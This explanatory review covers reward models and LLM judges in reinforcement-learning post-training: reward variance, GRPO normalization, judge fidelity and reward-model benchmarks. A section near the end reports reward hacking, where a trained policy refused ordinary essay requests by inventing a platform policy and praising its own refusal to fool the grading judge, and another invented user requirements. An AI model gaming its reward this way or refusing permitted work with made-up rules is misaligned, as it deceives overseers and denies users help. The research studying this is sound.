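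Because of the cube root, a variance 1,000 times lower makes the minimum time only 10 times longer. For the simplified policy, the limit is stricter:

time ≥ 2N(1 − e^(−γ/2)) / √V

where N is the number of training prompts and V is now the variance on the prompt in question. In the example, raising the average reward by 0.5 would take at least 57 steps' worth of training with the narrow reward model, against 0.6 with the wide one.

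A developer can't use the theorem to work out how much variance is enough. In the experiments below, answers could be 512 tokens long, so 8L² is about 2 million and the minimum time is tiny. J could also grow during training and make up for low variance, although Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this.

They also prove that, for the simplified policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with one reward model and fast with another at almost any level of accuracy. The slow model gives all answers nearly the same score, while the fast one gives a high score to one good answer and low scores to the rest, so it works even if it orders all the other answers wrongly. With 100 possible answers, the fast model's accuracy could be as low as 2%. These are constructed cases, so they show what is possible, not what is typical of real reward models. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate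 reward model is always optimal.

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on choosing training prompts for models that reason about images, gives a more optimistic result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm: a prompt's expected improvement is at least proportional to its reward variance. But Shang and colleagues point out that the variance can collapse during training. In the earlier example with one excellent answer, one mediocre answer and 69 bad ones, the gold reward has a starting variance of 0.70. The reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as bad starts at only 0.04, yet it trains the policy faster. Under the gold reward, the policy shifts toward the mediocre answer, and once it writes that answer 99.9% of the time and the excellent one 0.1%, the variance is only 0.00004.

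### What rescaling can fix

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 100 leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes its reward variance 10,000 times larger. In the example, multiplying the narrow model's scores by 100 and subtracting 1 gives the gold rewards. With these scores, the first training step would raise the average gold reward by 0.20, eight times as much as with the wide model.

The problem is more serious when scores spread widely on some prompts but hardly at all on others, or when they spread mostly among answers the policy rarely writes. Multiplying every score by the same number can't fix either case. Razin and colleagues also warn that multiplying the scores amplifies noise in the gradient, which developers estimate from a sample of answers. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends.

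They suggest training reward models to have larger margins but leave open how best to do it. Larger margins aren't always better, though. Fang and colleagues trained a soft-label reward model that had smaller margins than the hard-label one but held up better in PPO.

### Training with six reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model that they first trained on example answers. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and used ArmoRM's scores as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on answer pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs in which the policy had written both answers. The answers in the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback.

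The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. It still ranks every answer correctly, but on those prompts the policy gets almost no signal.

Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts, removed differences in scale and made the total variance 1. A reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the variation is between answers to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts.

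| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

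The policy was trained with RLOO, three times per reward model. The flattened ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even training directly on the gold reward raised it less than training on an imperfect reward model. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. With more accurate models, the policy also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

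They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different starting data and with another gold reward model. The table shows Pearson correlations with the gains after one epoch. The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in the model's own score | Variance and gold gain | Accuracy on the policy's answers and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy and gold gain |
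| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, other gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance predicts the gain in the reward model's own score very well, but part of this correlation comes from the units. If two policies both improve by one standard deviation of the scores for a prompt, the gain will be larger under the reward model whose scores vary more within prompts. The correlations with the gold gain don't have this problem, and most of them are much lower. With only six reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

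The flattened ArmoRM also has a large influence on these results. In the first experiment, the five ordinary reward models ranked in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so either property could explain why some worked better. The two rankings differed only in the third experiment, where variance hardly predicted the gold gain. Razin and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a lack of diversity, since the five variances ranged only from 0.69 to 0.76. The experiments therefore show that extremely uneven spread can make a perfectly accurate reward model work poorly for training, but not that variance predicts policy quality independently of accuracy among ordinary reward models.

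### One reward model, different policies

The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers. Reward model X gives 1 to the first and −1 to everything else, while Y gives 1 to the second and −1 to everything else. If a policy writes the first answer 25% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time, its reward variance is 0.75 under X and 0.0004 under Y. For a policy with those two frequencies swapped, the variances swap too. Razin and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the best reward model depends on the starting policy.

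They then trained six policies with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the first row. "Fine-tuned" means they trained the policy on UltraFeedback answers first.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
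| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RewardBench scores predicted the results here better than the theory might suggest. The highest-scoring reward model produced the best result for four of the six policies, although for one of those four the differences are within the noise. But for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the Tulu reward model was clearly better despite scoring 16 points lower on RewardBench. Matching the reward model's family to the policy's doesn't explain the pattern either, since the reward model built on Llama 3.2 was the best for Pythia-2.8B but only third for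 that Llama policy.

High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model prefers, even if that lowers the gold reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all six policies and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it produced the smallest gain in gold reward in four cases. When it trained the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, RM-Gemma-2B's score rose by 0.87 and the gold reward by only 0.24. When GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the reward model, its score rose by only 0.42, but the gold reward rose by 0.27. In the three-answer example, a reward model that reversed the gold order would have the same variance as gold, but the first training step would lower the average gold reward from −0.30 to −0.49.

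### Dividing by the group's spread

The theorem describes training on the scores themselves, but GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO without this division is equivalent to RLOO, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

With the division, the narrow reward model from the example would be as good as the gold reward. If a group contains each of the three answers once, both would give A an advantage of 1.22, B 0 and C −1.22. The wide model would still wrongly rank C above B, giving C 0 and B −1.22, and it would lose its early lead.

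Spread still affects the update after the division. If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update is still larger when the group is more evenly split. If one group of 16 answers has eight right and another has only one, the first group's update is, other things being equal, 4.3 times as large without the division and 2.1 times as large with it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division weights prompts differently, so GRPO generally doesn't follow the gradient of the original objective.

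The number of answers per group also matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison of public reward models using GRPO with two answers per prompt. If they used the standard division, the size of the gaps between scores had almost no influence on training. Yet the gold gain for Pythia-1B still ranged from 0.067 with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B to 0.131 with GRM-Gemma-2-2B. Those two reward models were equally accurate on the policy's answers, at 70.0%, so neither reward variance nor accuracy explains the difference.

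Dividing by the spread can also magnify noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The division gives both groups about the same advantages, although the second group's answers may be practically equal in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the risk by splitting each reward into true quality and random noise. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.05 for true quality and 0.1 for noise, then 80% of the variance in the advantages is noise. The division still makes this group's updates as large as those from a group with reliable scores.

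Experiments disagree on whether to remove the division:

- With a reward model similar to the ordinary Bradley-Terry kind, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that removing it improved results on two chat evaluations and made the answers more varied.
- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without it, in a single diagnostic run.
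- *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time on average. Without the division, this fell to 0%, and average accuracy barely changed.

The difference may come from the kind of reward. The first two papers used graded scores for open-ended answers, where small gaps can be mostly noise. *GDPO* combined two rewards, and it proposes normalizing each one separately before adding them.

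*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on language models that make recommendations, tested a graded reward equal to the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one person in 40 had named an item and nobody had named the others in the group, the division gave that single vote as much weight as a unanimous choice. In one run without length control, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with length control, and the paper describes the problem as a worst case. It still chose a reward of 0 or 1 for its own method, because the division can magnify that kind of reward only up to a limit.

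*ReDit* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adds random noise to rewards with only a few possible values, citing Razin and colleagues' theorem as a reason to increase variance. It reports faster training and better policies. But the theorem gives no reason to expect these gains, because noise that averages zero doesn't change an answer's expected reward, and so doesn't change the exact gradient that the theorem is about. If the noise helps, it must do so another way, for example by breaking ties within GRPO groups.

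### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three T5 models, small language models with 60 to 770 million parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The dataset had 3,853 training examples. For each of three qualities of the answers, they trained reward models for different numbers of steps so that their accuracy varied. A separate reward model for each quality then graded the policies.

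| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues suggest that overly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

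Variance only partly explains the results. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best-performing one gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality, at least with the smallest policy. These figures also describe how rewards varied during training, which differs from the spread among answers to one prompt.

Overoptimization doesn't consistently explain the results either. It could have occurred, because training continued until the KL divergence reached 20, far beyond the 5.9 of best-of-1,000. If the most accurate reward models had failed because they pushed the policy too far from its starting point, the best-performing ones should have kept it closer. They did for relevance, but for factuality and completeness the average KL divergence was higher with the best-performing model than with the most accurate one.

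Noise may be the simplest explanation. The settings list a single random seed, and the graders were hardly more accurate than the best reward models they were meant to judge. Picking the winner from many reward models also favours a "moderate" one. If ten of them produced equally good policies, the most accurate would win only 10% of the time by chance.

Razin and colleagues cite the paradox to support their argument, but they used different policies, reward models and data, so their experiments aren't a replication of it. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. That result doesn't rule out a peak at moderate accuracy for the small T5 models. Establishing one would require repeating the T5 experiment with several seeds and a much more accurate grader.

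## Using a language-model judge as the reward

In online reinforcement learning, a language-model judge can replace a reward model. The training code turns the judge's grades or comparisons into rewards. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people or with a stronger model. In two 2026 experiments that also trained policies, this agreement poorly predicted how well those policies performed.

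### Coarse grades and ties

Judges usually grade in whole numbers, so they often give two different answers the same score, as Malik and colleagues saw on RewardBench 2. Reward models almost never do, because their scores have many decimal places.

In online reinforcement learning, tied scores can remove the training signal. In a hypothetical example, a judge grades four answers to one prompt from 0 to 9.

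| Answer | Probability of a 7, 8 or 9 | Most likely grade | GRPO advantage | Expected grade | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0%, 60%, 40% | 8 | 0 | 8.4 | 1.37 |
| B | 5%, 80%, 15% | 8 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.34 |
| C | 15%, 80%, 5% | 8 | 0 | 7.9 | −0.34 |
| D | 40%, 60%, 0% | 8 | 0 | 7.6 | −1.37 |

The most likely grade is 8 for every answer, so with these grades all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. But the probabilities still favour A over D. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made use of them by multiplying each possible grade x by its probability p(x) and adding up the results:

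expected grade = Σ x · p(x)

Rounding grades to whole numbers can also reverse the sign of an answer's advantage. If four answers in a group have expected grades of 8.6, 8.4, 8.1 and 7.9, their rounded grades are 9, 8, 8 and 8. The second answer is above the group's average and should have an advantage of 0.56. After rounding, its advantage is −0.58, so training makes it less likely.

Expected grades may help less if the judge writes out its reasoning before it grades. The judge may already settle on one number in its reasoning, and that number then gets nearly all the probability. A developer could instead average the grades from several runs, which takes more compute.

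A judge's rating from a single run can also be unreliable. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges' ratings varied between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst case. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but by chance one gets a 7 and the others get an 8. GRPO gives the answer rated 7 an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others 0.38, so training pushes strongly against an answer that is as good as the rest.

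### Comparisons and the order of the answers

Judges can also compare answers, as in *R-Align*, where the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer. The reward is +1 if the judge prefers the policy's answer and −1 otherwise. With only two possible rewards, ties are still common. If a policy beats the reference 90% of the time, then 43% of GRPO groups of eight answers would contain only wins and so provide no signal. Stronger reference answers would make this rarer.

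In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in a group. Each answer's reward was the share of the others it beat. This spreads the rewards out, but a group of eight answers has 28 pairs to compare, and training took about six times as long as with grades.

Comparisons also introduce position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), describes the common remedy of judging each pair twice with the order swapped. If a judge always picks the first of two equally good answers, a single comparison gives one of them an unearned win, but judging both orders produces a tie. For a group of eight answers, this doubles the number of comparisons from 28 to 56.

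### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Because a comparison has only two possible outcomes, a judge can easily be right by luck. Suppose it recognises the better answer in a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

At 74% accuracy, k is only 48%. The other 26 points come from lucky guesses, which make up 35% of the right verdicts.

Measurements of judges' reasoning give similar figures. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether each judge's critique made the same main points as the written human comments in HelpSteer3, a dataset of answer pairs. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. On math problems, where a guess is rarely right, the same models almost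 never gave a correct answer with invalid reasoning.

A judge that picks the right answer for the wrong reason can do more harm in training than one that guesses at random. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A judge that prefers the first answer for its bullet points is scored as correct on a benchmark, but using it as the reward would train the policy to add bullet points whether or not the answer is sympathetic.

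### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align*, published in February 2026, tested whether these wrong reasons explain why accuracy predicts training results so badly. It first compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, which was built for judging. The two judges' accuracy was almost identical on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 (split into pairs, without Ties), and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes in Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

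Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on separate evaluations, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

The judges differed much more in their reasoning. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its right verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. *R-Align* combines this with accuracy in a fidelity score:

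fidelity = (pairs with the right verdict and a sound reason) / (all pairs)

The share of all verdicts that are right and have a sound reason equals accuracy multiplied by the share of right verdicts that have a sound reason. It is 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6% for RRM-32B and 74.1% × 0.60 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

A reason counts as sound if it matches a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined several people's comments into one explanation. The other two benchmarks have no such comments, only labels for which answer was better, so Gemini generated an explanation for each label. Gemini then identified the decisive points in the reference explanation and checked whether the judge had named them. Vague reasons fail this check, and valid reasons that differ from the reference can fail too. On a sample of 53 verdicts, Gemini's decisions agreed closely with human ones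 (F1 score of 0.90 out of 1).

### Training judges to give better reasons

The same team also proposed a way to train judges with reinforcement learning. The judge gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and another language model, gpt-oss-120b, accepts its reason, whereas the ordinary method rewards every right verdict. The team used both methods to train judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then compared them with Qwen3 models that had neither kind of judge training.

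They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The reward came from comparing each answer with a reference answer, and answers much longer than the reference automatically lost. The table shows each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and the policy's average over eight evaluations. The last two columns split the eight evaluations into five tests with checkable answers (math, science, code and precise instructions) and three chat evaluations.

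| Judge | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy average | Checkable tests | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the starting policy) | | | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, ordinary training | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, ordinary training | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
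| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

At both sizes, the R-Align judge produced a better policy than the ordinarily trained judge did, by 2.1 and 2.3 points. The two 8-billion-parameter judges differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy on HelpSteer3, so accuracy would have been little help in choosing between them.

All the improvement over the starting policy came from chat. On the checkable tests, every trained policy scored lower on average than the starting one, though the 14B R-Align judge's policy lost less than 1 point. The untrained 8B judge had the lowest fidelity of the six judges, but its policy had the highest average on these tests, by a narrow margin that came from the test of following precise instructions. The 14B R-Align judge's policy had the highest average on the two math exams, and the 8B R-Align judge's policy scored highest on code.

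### How far to trust the 0.95

*R-Align* reports that accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of only 0.37 with the policy's average score, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.95. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks. The paper doesn't state how many judges each correlation covers, but it was probably seven, the six in the table and RRM-32B. If RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8, the scores for these seven judges reproduce five of the six published correlations.

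The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, as a recalculation without it shows.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as published | Fidelity, as published | Accuracy without RRM-32B | Fidelity without RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

RRM-32B had average accuracy and very low fidelity, and it produced a bad policy, so including it lowers the correlation between accuracy and policy quality and raises the one for fidelity. This shows that accuracy alone may not identify a harmful judge, although it predicted policy quality fairly well among the other six. With seven judges, the 95% intervals for the correlations are also wide, from about −0.5 to 0.9 for accuracy on HelpSteer3 and from 0.7 to 0.99 for fidelity.

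The two R-Align judges also strongly affect the correlations. Their training rewarded nearly the same thing that fidelity measures, and they produced the two best policies. If they are left out as well, accuracy correlates more closely with the results than fidelity does on all three benchmarks. The four remaining judges are too few to show that accuracy is the better predictor, but they provide no evidence that fidelity predicts policy quality for judges trained in other ways. Ordinary training moved fidelity and the policy average in opposite directions at both sizes, although the policy averages changed by half a point or less.

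Fidelity also depends on who writes the reference explanations and how strictly the checker compares the judge's reasons with them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, *R-Align* found unsound reasons in 12% of correct verdicts, while Wang and colleagues found them in 26%.

The reference explanation matters because a critique is difficult to check without one. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques they had labelled as right or wrong. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether a critique was right, its answer matched the label 73% of the time. When they had it compare the critique's main points with a human critique, agreement rose to 92%. For GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, the same change raised agreement from 27% to 73%. A developer who wants to measure fidelity therefore needs good explanations as well as correct labels.

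### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Even a correct label can be hard to define. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied rating tasks in which raters must choose one verdict but may find several reasonable. People and language-model judges can choose differently even if they understand the answer in the same way.

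Suppose 30% of people think that "toxic" is the only reasonable label for a comment, 30% think the same of "not toxic", and 40% would accept either. If most of the undecided people choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, it becomes the majority label. Now take two judges:

- Judge X finds the same labels reasonable as people do, in the same proportions, but always picks "toxic" when undecided. It answers "toxic" 70% of the time, so an agreement test usually marks it wrong.
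- Judge Y misses the ambiguity and answers "not toxic" 90% of the time. The test usually marks it right.

A developer who wants to remove every comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should prefer X, since 70% would accept that label, but the agreement test favours Y. Agreement among the human raters, which limits how high a judge can score, doesn't reveal the problem either, because the forced labels don't show which raters were undecided.

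Guerdan and colleagues asked raters to mark every label that seemed reasonable, called a response set, instead of choosing only one. They compared response sets with forced labels on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as judges. Judges selected for their agreement with forced labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows how much can depend on the undecided raters. It tested five judges on an existing set of online comments. The raters could choose only one label for each comment, so Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about how many of those who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced labels throughout.

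If none of these raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude matched people's decisions about whether to remove a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small did so 6% of the time. If 30% would have accepted it, Claude matched people 55% of the time and Mistral Small 84%. We can't tell from the forced labels which assumption is right. Adding a "maybe" option for undecided raters would solve this in a yes-or-no task. In the early version's simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement metric did.

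These experiments tested judges for filtering content and estimating how common a property is, not for training a policy, but the same problem could arise in training. A judge that labels every doubtful answer "toxic" would push the policy away from all borderline answers. Its agreement with labels from people who were forced to pick one option wouldn't show whether those people would also want to avoid all borderline answers.

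### Eight judges with known agreement

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether agreement predicts training results. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, accuracy and similar qualities. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its grades. Some of these judges were trained to give the grade immediately, while others were trained to reason first, initially by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

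They measured agreement on 738 test cases with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but also accounts for how far apart two grades are. They then used each judge as the reward to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

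| Judge | How it learned to grade | Agreement (alpha × 100) | Policies' gold scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | From the gold judge's grades | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | From the gold judge's grades | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
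| 8B, short reasoning | From the gold judge's short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning | From the gold judge's medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than short, worse than long |
| 4B, long reasoning | From the gold judge's long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to very high levels |
| 8B, long reasoning | From the gold judge's long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to very high levels |

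Agreement with the gold judge would have been a poor basis for choosing among these judges. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained with it ended with low gold scores. Policies trained with the 4B judge with long reasoning scored far higher, even though that judge had lower agreement. Three of the judges had an agreement of 85.9 or 86.0, and their policies had three different outcomes.

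Agreement was more useful for comparing judges trained in the same way. Among the three 8B judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning, longer reasoning led to higher agreement and to policies with better gold scores. The more accurate judge also produced the better policy when two fine-tuned 8B judges were trained to pick the better of two answers. The judge that reasoned was 94.8% accurate and its policy earned high gold scores, while the judge that didn't reason was 90.0% accurate and its policy ended with low ones.

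The rubrics were lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt. They raised an untrained Qwen3-14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only about 2 points after training. Neither column of agreement scores indicates that the policies would still exploit the trained judge.

When the judge was a larger model without reasoning, the policy's gold score generally peaked higher and declined later. A developer who stopped training early might therefore get a reasonable policy with such a judge. But the developer couldn't tell when to stop from the judge's own grades, which kept rising to nearly the maximum of 9 while the gold scores fell. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline.

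Training with reasoning judges also takes much more compute. The judge with long reasoning generated an average of 982 tokens before each grade, compared with 43 for the judge with short reasoning. A full run took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the judge. That is about 7,680 GPU-hours, ten times as many as one of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

### High scores for useless answers

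The policies with the highest gold scores gave bad answers. Liu and colleagues read answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge. When asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. They inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy.

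The gold judge's instructions already included warnings against manipulative answers, because such answers had appeared in earlier trials. Liu and colleagues added more specific warnings, but the gold judge still didn't detect the trick.

It also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a policy's answers with another model's, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers, scored 86.2% on them, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. This second policy's answers included made-up requirements that GPT-4.1 treated as the user's.

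Agreement did not predict the gold scores, but those scores did not measure quality either. Policies trained with some of the reasoning judges learned to get higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, which does not show that reasoning judges train better policies.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the gold judge's reasoning gave the smaller judges more detailed guidance than its grades alone. The smaller judges may also have copied the gold judge's blind spots, so that a policy that learned to exploit them would get high grades from both. This would explain why policies trained with reasoning judges that had never seen the gold judge's reasoning didn't get the same high gold scores, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

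The gold judge's own reasons may also be weak. In *R-Align*'s tests on HelpSteer3, gpt-oss-120b judged 76.5% of pairs correctly, but its fidelity was only 47.4%, lower than the 54.0% of the much smaller 14B R-Align judge.

Arena-Hard-V2 is also one of the three chat evaluations in *R-Align*'s policy average, so some of the improvement there could come from answers that judges rate higher but that are no better. A complete collapse is unlikely, because a policy that refused every request would score close to zero on the checkable math and code tests, and all six policies stayed within about 4 points of the starting average on those tests.

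## Testing for weaknesses that training will exploit

Online reinforcement learning moves the policy toward answers that earn more reward than they should. A scoring error too rare to affect a benchmark's average can therefore come to dominate what the policy writes, as with the flaw described earlier that appeared in one answer in 1,000.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for an apology, and the starting policy apologises in one answer out of 1,000. The policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty satisfies

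π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · e^(r/β)

With β at 0.05, as in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the extra half point multiplies the odds of an apology by e^10, or about 22,000. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy apologises 96% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, but each step moves the policy toward it.

A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted DPO results slightly better than its average score did. But looking at the weakest category helps only if the benchmark has a category that covers the weakness, so newer tests check for particular kinds of error.

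A reward model that is robust to rewording can still fail to detect flawed reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Rewording a correct solution barely changed their scores, but they often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* also reports that a policy trained on such scores earned nearly perfect rewards while solving less than 4% of the math problems.

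### Plain right answers against elaborate wrong ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer a correct answer even when a wrong one looks more impressive. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts.

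| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Hard accuracy is the share of hard comparisons in which the right answer scores higher. A reward model that scored answers only on style would get 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

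In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy made false by changing one word. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

Frick and colleagues used five of the reward models in Liu and colleagues' results to label DPO pairs. The last column repeats the Arena scores of the policies trained on those pairs. The score before training was 1178.

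| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Arena score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 1176 |
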